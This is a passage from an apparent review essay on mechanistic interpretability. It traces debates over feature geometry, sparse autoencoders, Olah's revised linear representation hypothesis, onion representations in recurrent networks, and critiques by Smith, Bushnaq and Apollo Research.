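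Feature splitting is Mendel's other piece of evidence. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, an atom for mathematics may split into separate atoms for algebra and geometry. The new atoms tend to lie close together, which suggests that position reflects meaning and perhaps hierarchy.

But splitting partly reflects how researchers train autoencoders. *A is for Absorption* showed that a general atom often stays inactive on inputs where it should be active, because a more specific atom has taken over its role. An atom for words beginning with "e" might respond to every such word except "elephant", which has its own atom. The cause is the pressure for sparsity, which favors one active atom over two.

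This allows a more ordinary explanation of the neighbourhoods. Suppose the network has three orthogonal directions of equal length, for mathematics, algebra and geometry. If the autoencoder learns one atom for mathematics plus algebra and another for mathematics plus geometry, the cosine between the two atoms is 0.5, even though the network's own directions are orthogonal. The order of the days is harder to explain this way, because a component shared by all seven days would raise every cosine between them and leave them in no particular order.

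### Are the circles exceptions?

Mendel suspected that researchers had found circles first because circles are easy to find. They fit in two dimensions, so they show up on an ordinary plot, and researchers already knew to look for them from earlier work on modular addition. Once some structure of this kind had turned up, he thought it more natural to assume that it was everywhere than to believe in superposition "plus an occasional circle".

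Eric Michaud, who had worked with Engels on the search for circles, replied that interesting geometry "didn't seem ubiquitous" in what they had examined. Of the 500 GPT-2 clusters they had plotted, he listed 12 as possibly interesting, and several of these were simple scales, such as numbers ordered by size or a contrast between "up" and "down". He agreed, though, that the picture of features as independent, nearly orthogonal directions was wrong. Another commenter questioned the search method, since someone who looked only at two-dimensional views of a four-dimensional cube might mistake it for a circle.

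Another objection was that circles should be expected for anything cyclic. They are essentially the only nontrivial way to represent addition that wraps around, so they would keep turning up whether or not anyone was biased towards them. This explains why researchers found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, but it doesn't support the idea that every other concept has an equally rich arrangement. Michaud's search doesn't refute that idea either, because it could reveal only shapes visible in two dimensions. In 2024 Mendel had good evidence that placement sometimes matters, but the claim that it nearly always does was mostly a hunch.

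### What the correlations concede

Mendel allowed that someone could defend a more sophisticated kind of superposition by specifying the correlations between features and treating all other details of the arrangement as random. He was unsure whether a large table of correlations would count as something a person understands. In a later review, Adam Scherlis judged that the post held up well but complained that this allowance was "giving the entire game away", since the full set of correlations nearly determines the vectors.

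Scherlis is right if "correlation" means the cosine between two vectors. For vectors of equal length, the cosines between all pairs determine the whole arrangement, up to a rotation or reflection of the space. A defender of superposition could therefore use a table of these cosines to reproduce the order of the days exactly. But the table would only restate the decoder matrix in another form. With 100 million features, it would cover about 5,000 trillion pairs, making it far larger than the matrix and no easier to understand.

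If "correlation" means how often two features are active together, the allowance concedes much less. Researchers can measure this without looking at the vectors, then check whether it predicts their positions. In the idealised week it does not. Only one day is ever active at a time, so if the days are equally common, every pair has the same correlation, and swapping Tuesday and Friday changes nothing in the table. To recover the order, one would need statistics from longer passages, where Monday might appear near Tuesday more often than near Friday. (Models that derive geometry from such statistics followed in 2026.)

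Consistent with this, Michaud reported that he and his colleagues found no interesting clusters when they grouped atoms by how often they were active together instead of by cosine similarity.

Another commenter proposed an intermediate version, in which the total interference that a feature receives from all others matters, but not which features it comes from. The swap tests this version too. For each day, the squares of its cosines with the other six add up to 2.5 both before and after the swap, so these totals alone can't explain why the days are in calendar order. The commenter considered this version more or less refuted.

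Mendel's own word for superposition, "incomplete", fits the evidence better than Scherlis's claim that superposition is incompatible with the observed geometry. Scherlis's claim holds for a strict version of superposition, in which cosines between features differ from zero only because the space has too few dimensions for them all to be orthogonal. It is too strong for the 2022 version, because Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features form particular arrangements in their toy model.

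### What might fill the gap

Mendel thought the missing account could take one of three forms. One possibility is that there is no general theory, and researchers would have to explain each circle, tetrahedron or tight cluster separately. He found this plausible but thought it much too early to conclude, and suggested that a catalogue of the common shapes would be useful even if this were true.

Alternatively, superposition might be supplemented by a theory of placement, which would use new concepts to describe how the features are arranged once they have been listed. The closest existing idea was a tree built from feature splitting, with mathematics as the parent of algebra and geometry. The distance between two features on the tree might measure how differently the network later processes them. But a tree cannot describe the days of the week, because they form a ring, which has two paths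 between any two points where a tree has only one. A commenter replied that a tree could describe the large-scale arrangement, with circles appearing locally.

Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction about sparse dictionaries, which treat an activation vector as "a bag of features" with no internal structure. They think this could be a fundamental problem for current methods if understanding a network requires knowing where each feature lies relative to all the others. The approach may still work if only relations between a few neighbouring features matter.

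The last possibility is that a new theory replaces superposition and explains why sparse autoencoders work as well as they do. Mendel gave this a substantial probability and supported it with a thought experiment about a "semantic space". Every sentence on the internet is a point in this space, and the distance between two points always matches the difference in meaning between the sentences. The points would form clusters, because the internet contains many similar sentences. A sentence about a blue boat would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. A list of the clusters would be a useful description of the space, but the clusters would only be a by-product of organising it by distance in meaning.

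Training a sparse autoencoder is somewhat like clustering, so its atoms could be by-products of another organisation even if they are interpretable and reconstruct the activations well. Mendel adds that real activation spaces are not semantic spaces. A model uses only part of the structure in its training data, and an interpretability method may pick out a different part. For example, a very flexible probe can find patterns that the model cannot use. He concludes that researchers should look only for structure that the network can compute with.

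The thought experiment does not provide an alternative theory, and Mendel noted that it becomes less convincing as autoencoders improve, because any rival theory would then have to explain more accurate results. To make progress, he favoured studying small networks that researchers could work out how to describe correctly. They could train a network to imitate a known logical circuit, reverse-engineer what it had learned, and see how much of this a sparse autoencoder recovers. When Scherlis reviewed the post, he had not heard of a theory that resolved the tension.

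### Measuring the cloud of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure in the cloud of atoms at three scales, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They also looked for trapezoids, in which two steps have the same direction but different lengths, as the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern might.

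Their search among the atoms found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations, and found that differences in word length were distorting the shapes. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than the other three words in its group. A statistical method called linear discriminant analysis removed the effect of such differences and made the shapes far clearer. However, this method looks for the projection that best separates groups the researchers have already labelled, so some improvement was to be expected.

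The evidence is stronger at the middle scale. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 atoms in layer 12 were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the atoms by this co-occurrence, without using the positions of the vectors, and then checked whether each group occupied its own region of the space. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group divided roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

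They compared these groups with clusters based on cosine similarity, and also trained a classifier to predict an atom's group from its vector. Agreement with the clusters was 954 standard deviations above what they got by shuffling the labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy on random vectors. These figures rule out chance, which a flat map alone could not do. The relationship may still be modest, because with thousands of atoms even a modest association can be many standard deviations from zero.

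At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the cloud of atoms along each of its principal components. The variance fell off approximately as a power law, whereas a round cloud would have nearly equal variance in every direction. The decline was steepest in the middle layers, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 compared with about −0.25 near either end of the model. They suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components.

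None of these measurements would detect the swap of Tuesday and Friday. The overall shape of the cloud depends only on which vectors it contains, so exchanging two labels doesn't change it. A group of atoms that are active in the same documents would probably include all seven days, whatever their order. Parallelograms don't describe a circle either, because they require the step from one day to the next to always point in the same direction, and on a circle the step from Monday to Tuesday is at an angle to the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. Li and colleagues say that they have not explained why the structure forms.

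### A graph of the features

The mathematician Gunnar Carlsson has proposed organising the features as a graph, which would preserve relations between neighbours. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, from early 2025, presents the approach as a response to the geometry problem that Sharkey and colleagues had raised. It compares the potential benefit to one in signal processing, where Fourier analysis depends on knowing that periodic data have a circular geometry.

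The method, Mapper, divides a set of points into overlapping groups. Each group becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their groups share at least one point. If the points form a ring, a suitable choice of groups produces a ring of nodes. One example, using atoms from GPT-2 small, includes a chain of three nodes. The words that activate the atoms run from "attributed to" and "associated with", through "connect" and "belong", to "in conjunction with" and "listening to". According to the paper, the chain moves from conceptual relationships to more explicit ones. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement by eye, and there is no comparison with random data.

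One can detect the swap with a graph that joins atoms whose vectors are close. Monday's neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday in calendar order, and Sunday and Friday after the swap. The graph is a ring in both cases, so one has to read the labels to see the difference. The graph also does not explain the order or show whether the model uses it.

The GPT-2 graphs in *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* do not test placement in this way. According to a comment below the post, they join atoms whose activity is correlated across a body of text, and in the idealised week such correlations are the same for every pair of days. The commenter introduced a notebook that builds graphs from the decoder vectors instead. These graphs revealed a large group of atoms that carry information about the previous token. The language model that labelled the atoms had described most of this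 group wrongly, so researchers learned something from the positions of the vectors that the list of descriptions had missed, much as Mendel would have predicted. The commenter suggested that a single attention head might produce or read all of these atoms, but had not yet checked.

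## Redefining linearity to admit multidimensional features (July 2024 to 2026)

Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a set of research notes that the company asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. He drew a different lesson from the calendar circles. He wrote that they had helped his team see that its 2022 definition of "linear representation" conflated two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed that the term should mean only the second claim.

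Olah thought the second claim mattered far more, because most interpretability methods would need only small changes if some features have several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to understand a network's weights if features do not behave linearly. Engels and colleagues later drew the same distinction when they changed the title of their paper from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

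### Addition and scaling

Olah's definition has two conditions. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a feature gets stronger or weaker as its vector gets longer or shorter. One can write both conditions as

x = b + r₁u₁(θ₁) + r₂u₂(θ₂) + …

Here θᵢ is the value of feature i, such as which day it is, uᵢ(θᵢ) is the vector for that value, and rᵢ is the intensity, which is never negative. The constant b allows the zero point to lie away from the origin. Each uᵢ was a fixed direction in the 2022 version, but it can now trace out a manifold as θᵢ varies. Later work calls this form an additive mixture of manifolds.

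As the intensity of a value falls to zero, the point representing it moves in a straight line to the origin. All the points on this ray represent the same value at different intensities, so a different value must lie at a different angle.

This rules out some shapes. A circle centred on the zero point is allowed, because every ray in its plane meets it exactly once. A circle is ruled out if the zero point lies in its plane but outside it, because some rays cross the circle twice, and two different days would differ only in the length of their vectors. A circle whose plane misses the zero point is allowed, because its rays form a cone. The shape that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the circle's radius grew with overall intensity, looks much like such a cone.

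Their own sum of subspaces omits the scaling condition. It requires each feature to be statistically irreducible but lets a feature use its subspace in any way, including one in which length carries meaning. Olah's version constrains the geometry instead. He wrote that features can add without confusion if each manifold is nearly orthogonal to the other features, though this is not strictly necessary.

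Adding vectors can combine values of different features, but not two values of the same feature. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the vectors for Monday and Thursday add up to a vector that points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is 0.45 times as long as either original vector. To represent both days in one activation vector, a network must store them some other way. The conditions also don't restrict the order of the days. A week with Tuesday and Friday swapped satisfies them too, so Mendel's argument that superposition leaves the order unexplained still holds.

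### Rays, probes and continuity

Much of the evidence for the 2022 hypothesis came from probing and steering, and researchers usually described it in terms of directions. Olah argued that this evidence still supports the hypothesis when features are allowed to be multidimensional. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as "Monday", and even if the days of the week lie on a circle, Monday still corresponds to a ray. Steering towards Monday means adding a vector along that ray. The Othello results and similar findings are therefore evidence that features add and scale, but not good evidence that features are one-dimensional.

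On this account, a ring is an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the others. Olah conceded that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but he suggested continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a single continuous feature.

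Engels and colleagues' test with times of day seemed to find this, but Gupta and colleagues later found that the time of day is represented mostly outside the plane that contains the weekdays. By Olah's criterion, the weekdays now look more like seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a ring.

Olah also worried that, even when a manifold does turn out to be continuous, a later layer may struggle to tell neighbouring points apart because they are nearly parallel. In the idealised week, a reading along Monday's ray is still 0.62 when the day is Tuesday. He considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but was unsure how to formulate it or whether it belonged in the definition.

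A network can separate neighbouring points by bending the manifold through extra dimensions. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 did this by placing the numbers on several circles at once. On a single circle that the numbers go round once, the cosine between neighbours is 0.998. Adding a second circle of the same size, which the numbers go round ten times, lowers it to 0.92. The numbers still form a single closed loop, now in four dimensions. Olah warned that the later principal components of a manifold may be what keeps its points apart, even when the first few look clean and it is tempting to dismiss the rest as noise. The same warning applies to any plot of a circle in two principal components.

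### Position stored as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) soon provided a counterexample to the revised hypothesis. It studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store information about it in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. Each training sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and the network had to repeat it after a start marker. During the repetition, each token the network produced became its next input. The researchers trained five networks of each size, with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, on a million sequences.

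They first guessed that each position in a sequence would have its own subspace. They looked for these subspaces by training a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions, while keeping the network's weights fixed. To test the guess, they ran the network on two sequences and copied the values in, for example, the third token's subspace from the first run into the second. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the second sequence with only its third token replaced. They then tried a variant with one subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens.

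Both ideas worked for large networks but failed for the smallest, even though the smallest could also do the task. The researchers found a clue in the update gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In a network with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, the gates closed abruptly and at different times, so each token was stored in its own part of the state. In a network with only 64, the gates all closed gradually together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

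This suggested that the tokens share one space and that the size of a token's vector encodes its position. Suppose that every step shrinks the vector tenfold. The sequence b, c, c becomes

b + 0.1c + 0.01c = b + 0.11c

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the largest component, b, receives it back as input and subtracts it. That leaves 0.11c, so the network outputs c next. Subtracting 0.1c leaves 0.01c, which gives the final c. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. Multiplying the whole vector by 0.1 moves every token one place later in the sequence instead of making it weaker, so the code fails the scaling condition.

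To check that real networks work this way, the researchers replaced the token at position j by changing the hidden state h to

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

E contains a learned vector for each token, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The learned numbers g, γ, β and b set the scale for each entry of the hidden state. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the task, then the accuracy of each intervention, in per cent.

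| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, no intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the learned dependence on position, the scaled vectors reached only 21 per cent.

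The result in the last row is not enough to show that a network uses onions, because the scaled vectors also work on large networks that store tokens in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the large networks' gates, which also close in order. The case for onions in the small networks combines the success of the scaled vectors with the failure of both subspace tests. Small size alone does not explain that failure, because the search for subspaces succeeded on equally small networks trained without their own outputs as input. Probes also support onions, since neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-number networks, but probes that removed one token at a time could.

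In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered a similar code that packs two numbers into one, but they doubted that gradient descent would learn the sharp rounding it needs. The GRUs seem to get this rounding with almost no extra learning, because the output is always one definite token and the network receives that token back before it reads the next layer.

It is unclear how far the result extends. A network with a hidden state of 64 numbers had to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position, and larger networks, which had more room, used subspaces. An onion representation also suits only tasks that read the tokens back in order, forwards or in reverse, because the network cannot reach the fifth token without removing the first four. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models also have few dimensions relative to what they represent, but they did not look for onion representations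 in transformers.

### Two senses of "it is all directions"

In one sense, an onion always consists of directions, because every point in it is a sum of vectors along the 64 axes of the hidden state. The same is true of any set of activation vectors in that space, whatever its shape. No experiment could contradict the claim, so we learn nothing about networks from it.

The claim has content only if each direction means something by itself, so that a reading along it is informative whatever the other readings are. Two perpendicular axes through the circle of weekdays do not meet this standard well. Tuesday and Sunday both read 0.62 along Monday's axis, and any other perpendicular pair would serve equally well. Using one ray per day works better, because Monday's ray always means Monday, but there are more rays than dimensions and their readings interfere. In an onion representation, the direction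 for c shows that c occurs somewhere in the sequence, but no direction stands for "the third token is c".

The onion is still an imperfect counterexample. If the feature is "token c" and 0.11 is its strength, the simplified hidden state is a weighted sum of directions, as the 2022 definition requires. The number does not measure how strongly c is present, though, because its digits list the positions where c occurs, and the network uses them that way. But researchers are similarly flexible in other cases. When a network stores a city's latitude along a direction, they call the representation linear because they treat the latitude itself as the strength, even though a higher latitude means a different place, not a more intense one.

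| Case | What counts as the feature | One direction per feature? | Adds and scales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello disc | The disc is "mine" | Yes | Yes |
| Weekdays as seven spokes | Each day | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous ring around the zero point | Place on the ring | No | Yes |
| Onion | A token at a given position | No | No |
| Onion | A token, with its positions as its strength | Yes | Only in form |

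### Some features or all of them

Defining linearity does not settle how many features are linear. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Finding more directions adds little support for the strong version, because linear tools will find linear features whatever else a network contains. Csordás and colleagues presented the onion as a counterexample to the strong version. It refutes the claim that all features are directions, but a small network trained on one artificial task can hardly refute the claim that the vast majority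 are.

Smith also separated out the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together with the strong hypothesis, this assumption implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. Some researchers had proposed showing that a model is safe by checking every feature in such a catalogue. Smith thought it far from clear that this would work if either assumption failed.

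A catalogue of features can be misleading even when the network represents them linearly. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with too many atoms may learn nine, one for each combination, which adds detail without showing how the model combines colour and shape. A direction might also track an intermediate quantity, such as a program's loop counter, that makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

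Smith's deeper objection is that a network may know things without representing them explicitly anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may prefer one chess move to another because a long search found better positions after it, yet that reason may not be encoded anywhere in the system. Olah's revision does not answer this objection, since it concerns the form of explicit representations, and Smith thought it left most of his arguments unchanged. A defender could reply that knowledge without a representation is not a feature, so the strong hypothesis does not apply to it. The hypothesis could then be true, but a catalogue of features would not be a complete catalogue of what the network knows. The prospect of a complete catalogue was the main practical reason for wanting the hypothesis to be true.

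In the comments, Smith proposed testing whether a large enough sparse autoencoder converges on a fixed set of true features, as strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict. As far as he knew, nobody had observed this, even in toy models. One commenter had found that steering with many concepts worked poorly and took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. The commenter also pointed out that existing methods could not show whether the strong hypothesis was false or whether it was true but people could not interpret the features.

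### Whether the hypothesis can still fail

By 2026 the hypothesis was more often assumed than tested. Lee and colleagues found 2 new papers on Google Scholar that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many papers invoke it to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering. They usually rely on the weak version, which says only that some features are represented linearly. This version is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply to a counterexample that it is not one of those features.

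Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim smaller. A researcher must first specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the distribution D of inputs. The feature then has a linear representation if there are weights W and an offset b for which

E[ℓ(W·emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, averaged over inputs x from D

Here emb(x) is the activation vector, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, ℓ measures the error and ε is the tolerance. The claim that the model uses the representation requires separate evidence that intervening on the representation changes the output as a change in the feature would.

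The onion networks' memory of the whole sequence does not meet this condition, because a linear probe could not recover the sequence. The weekday circle can meet it. The target y(x) can be a list of numbers, so it can be a point on a circle, and Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe that maps activation vectors onto such points. With a reasonable tolerance, the weekdays therefore have a linear representation under this definition, although Lee and colleagues list them among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. If the target is instead the number of the day, from 0 to 6, no linear probe on the plane can recover it, because the numbers jump from 6 back to 0 between neighbouring days. Since the result depends on the target, a researcher has to fix the target before running the test.

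It also matters which layer a claim about linearity refers to. According to Lee and colleagues, the theorems that explain why linear structure should form apply only to the last layer, just before the model scores possible next words. In experiments, linear structure is clearest in the middle layers. A paper that cites the theorems to justify a probe in those layers therefore has less support than it seems to.

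These more precise claims are less general. The 2022 hypothesis was useful because it led people to expect directions for features nobody had studied yet, as Nanda did with Othello. A separate claim for each feature, layer and dataset can be proved wrong, but it gives no basis for predicting how an unstudied feature is represented. A claim about the share of a model's features that pass would restore some of the lost generality. Estimating that share would require a fair sample of features that did not come from a linear method, and it is hard to see where to get one.

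### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, attribute part of the confusion to people using "direction" for different mathematical objects. A feature may be a displacement added to activations, as in steering; a probe, which maps an activation vector to a number; a term in a sum, as in superposition; or a whole subspace. They regard these as different hypotheses. Because a subspace can have two dimensions, they agree with Olah that the circle of weekdays is compatible with linearity.

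The differences appear when the coordinates of the activation space change. A "group action" specifies precisely which changes count as mere redescriptions. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation vector h into Ah. A displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed) to give the same readings. In two dimensions, let the displacement and the probe both be (1, 1), and let A double the first coordinate. The displacement becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). They were parallel and are now about 37 degrees apart, although every reading is unchanged.

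Sometimes the network's architecture allows such a change. In standard attention, the model compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's function exactly the same, so that function does not determine the angle between two query vectors. This transformation does not affect the main stream of activations that runs between layers, where researchers have found most of the circles.

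Olah's two conditions, addition and scaling, do not depend on the choice of coordinates, because every invertible linear map sends sums to sums and rays to rays. Such a map can change the angle between nearly orthogonal directions and squash a circle into an ellipse, so near-orthogonality and roundness do depend on the coordinates. The map preserves the order of the days around the ring, except that a reflection may reverse its direction.

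Victor Veitch had tried to unify the definitions in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* He began with three, based on parallel word pairs, probes and steering vectors, and noted that they have no obvious connection. He then showed that they coincide under the corrected inner product that he, Park and Choe had proposed. This result is consistent with Yao and colleagues' analysis, because matching probes with displacements requires an inner product. But someone has to choose the inner product, and Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the final layer.

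Splitting the hypothesis into several versions makes each one easier to refute, but it also lets a defender switch versions after seeing a result, the same way of avoiding refutation that Lee and colleagues complained about. For example, the onion networks fail the tests for subspaces and probes, yet in the simplified account their hidden state is still a weighted sum of token directions. To prevent such switching, researchers have to state in advance which version they are testing.

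### A feature as any geometric structure

Definitions of "feature" have meanwhile diverged. Lee and colleagues use the word for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network, so a feature is part of the input's meaning. Smith uses it in much the same way, with a separate word for the direction that represents a feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space, tied to a concept, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" that concept.

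This definition has the advantage of covering directions, planes, rings and surfaces, so researchers can discover a feature's shape instead of assuming it. Barez and colleagues can therefore treat the linear representation hypothesis as a separate claim about which concepts have directions, and they judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The definition's causal requirement also excludes information that a probe can read but the model never uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure that meets the definition may be only one of several for the same concept. For instance, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

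But the definition excludes very little. Read literally, it allows a feature to be the set of all activation vectors at one layer from which a model goes on to mention Paris, however tangled that set's shape. Membership of the set predicts that the model will mention Paris, and moving an activation vector into the set makes the model do so. For the same reason, any concept that a model can express would have a feature. Barez and colleagues presumably have simpler structures in mind, but they deliberately leave the mathematical form open.

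The definition also leaves "activation" vague for features other than directions. For a direction, activation is the length of the projection onto it. A ring requires both an intensity and an angle, which Olah's conditions provide. In an onion representation, one can read the third token only after removing the first two.

Features also become difficult to count, although the superposition hypothesis requires that they can be counted. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the days of the week could be one feature for the concept "day of the week", seven features for the individual days, or eight features, counting both.

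## Features of the activations versus features of the model (2024 to 2026)

One way to decide whether the days of the week are one feature or seven is to examine how later layers use them. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who worked at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, thinks other approaches are unlikely to settle the question. He argues that activations can contain clear, interpretable structure that the network does not use, and that methods that analyze only activations will often pick out this structure.

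### The fat giraffe

Bushnaq imagines a transformer that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a drawing and contain nothing specific to giraffes. Suppose someone trains a sparse autoencoder on these later layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guesses that the atoms would correspond to animals, with one for giraffes and another for elephants. A larger dictionary might add one for "fat giraffe".

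Anyone who set the fifty numbers to suitable values could make the network draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A researcher who knew the attributes could predict this. A researcher who saw these atoms might instead conclude that the network packs thousands of animal features into a small space by superposition, and could not predict the unicorn from that list of animals.

The autoencoder favours animals because each drawing needs only one animal atom, whereas nearly all fifty attributes have nonzero values in every drawing. Bushnaq thinks good variables are usually more like the attributes. For example, the temperature and volume of a gas are useful because they can occur in any combination. A sparsity penalty discourages such variables.

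One reply was that language models, unlike the animal drawer, can do a vast number of tasks but do only about one at a time. The fifty attributes would then be sparse, since they would be inactive while the model was parsing Latin or completing a computer program. A dictionary that had to cover every task might also lack room for a thousand animals and contain the fifty attributes instead. This is plausible, but it means that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

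Another participant in the discussion had trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, then again after randomising the model's weights. The atoms from the random network looked much worse. The most interesting ones responded to a single token, and most were active on more than a tenth of all tokens with no obvious pattern. So good atoms depend on something the network has learned. But the animal drawer would also pass this test, since its fifty numbers exist only because of training, and the autoencoder would still turn them into atoms for animals.

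### Counting the giraffe twice

The network in the first example never uses "giraffe" as a unit when it draws, but the model in Bushnaq's later counterexample uses both the animals and the attributes. This counterexample separates three assumptions. The first is that the value of each feature i on input x is a single number, cᵢ(x). The second is that later layers can read this number linearly, so that cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ · a(x), where a(x) is the activation vector and fᵢ is the feature's vector. The third is that the activation vector is the weighted sum of all the features' vectors, as in the 2022 hypothesis.

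Bushnaq thinks that many researchers take the third assumption to follow from the other two, and his example shows that it does not.

A language model might represent a thousand animals as vectors in a fifty-dimensional subspace spanned by fifty attribute directions. Some circuits (parts of the network that carry out one computation) read the attributes. One of them might link a furry animal in the room to trouble for people with allergies. The direction for size might also be used for houses and economies. Other circuits read whole animals to look up facts about elephants or parrots. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, all of which it can read linearly.

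An example with two orthogonal attributes is enough to show why the features can't all be included in one sum. The first coordinate is size, the second is furriness, and a giraffe is (0.9, 0.3).

As attributes: 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.3)

As an animal: 1 × (0.9, 0.3) = (0.9, 0.3)

As both: (0.9, 0.3) + (0.9, 0.3) = (1.8, 0.6)

All three feature values can be read from the activations. The two attributes are the coordinates, and the first coordinate plus one third of the second equals 1 for a giraffe. But a sum over all three features counts the giraffe twice, once through its attributes and once as its own feature.

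Halving the coefficients, to 0.5 for the giraffe and 0.45 and 0.15 for the attributes, would make the sum right again. But the circuits read the original values of 1, 0.9 and 0.3. A diagram of the model's computation that used the halved values would make a circuit that looks up facts about giraffes appear to get half its input from "giraffe" and half from the attributes. In the full example, each circuit that looks up facts about an animal would connect to all fifty attributes, and each circuit that reads one attribute would connect to a thousand animals. Keeping only the animals, or only the attributes, makes some circuits look simple and the rest look more complicated.

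No single list of features contains everything the model uses. This problem differs from the ones that led Olah to revise the definition of linearity, because the animals and the attributes both satisfy his conditions of addition and scaling.

Commenters objected that if an elephant is just its attributes, then the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is shorthand. Bushnaq agreed that the model could not represent an elephant without its attributes, but replied that by the same reasoning the real units would be individual neurons, since every direction is a combination of neurons, and few people expect to understand a network that way. A commenter also objected that the model could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq answered that this was not quite right, because the model can't set a rabbit's attributes to arbitrary values. It can add a few attribute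 vectors to the "rabbit" vector, and circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. Similarly, it could represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" vector to the "elephant" vector. An ordinary elephant would typically give a false reading of about 1/√50, or 0.14, along any one attribute, which is normal interference for features in superposition.

Bushnaq counts a direction as a feature if some circuit reads it, while his critics also require the feature to vary independently of the others. His criterion is better for explaining circuits, because a description in attributes alone would need fifty connections for every fact about an animal. His example is invented, so it does not show whether real models contain such overlapping lists. He expects them to be very common, because he sees no reason for a model's many circuits to use the same set of directions.

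### Four ways to find the wrong features

In January 2025, Apollo Research published a more general critique of methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation. Apollo distinguished features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. One could look for features of the activations by seeking the shortest description of the activations, and for features of the model by seeking the decomposition that gives the simplest causal diagram of the whole model. Apollo gave four reasons why the two kinds of features might differ.

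Activations can inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, x and y, and all its inputs happen to lie on a complicated curve. If the network treats x and y as unrelated, the curve comes from the data and plays no part in the computation, but it will still appear in a plot of the activations. GPT-2's circle of weekdays might be an example, since the model performs at about chance on the weekday problems, though it may use the circle for something else.

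Even when a network does use a curve, an autoencoder may divide it in the wrong places. The critique imagines a curve in ten dimensions that a dictionary covers with 500 atoms, each for a short segment. The model might instead use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely along a few crucial stretches. The activations alone don't show which stretches are crucial. (How dictionaries break up curves became a subject of its own in 2026.)

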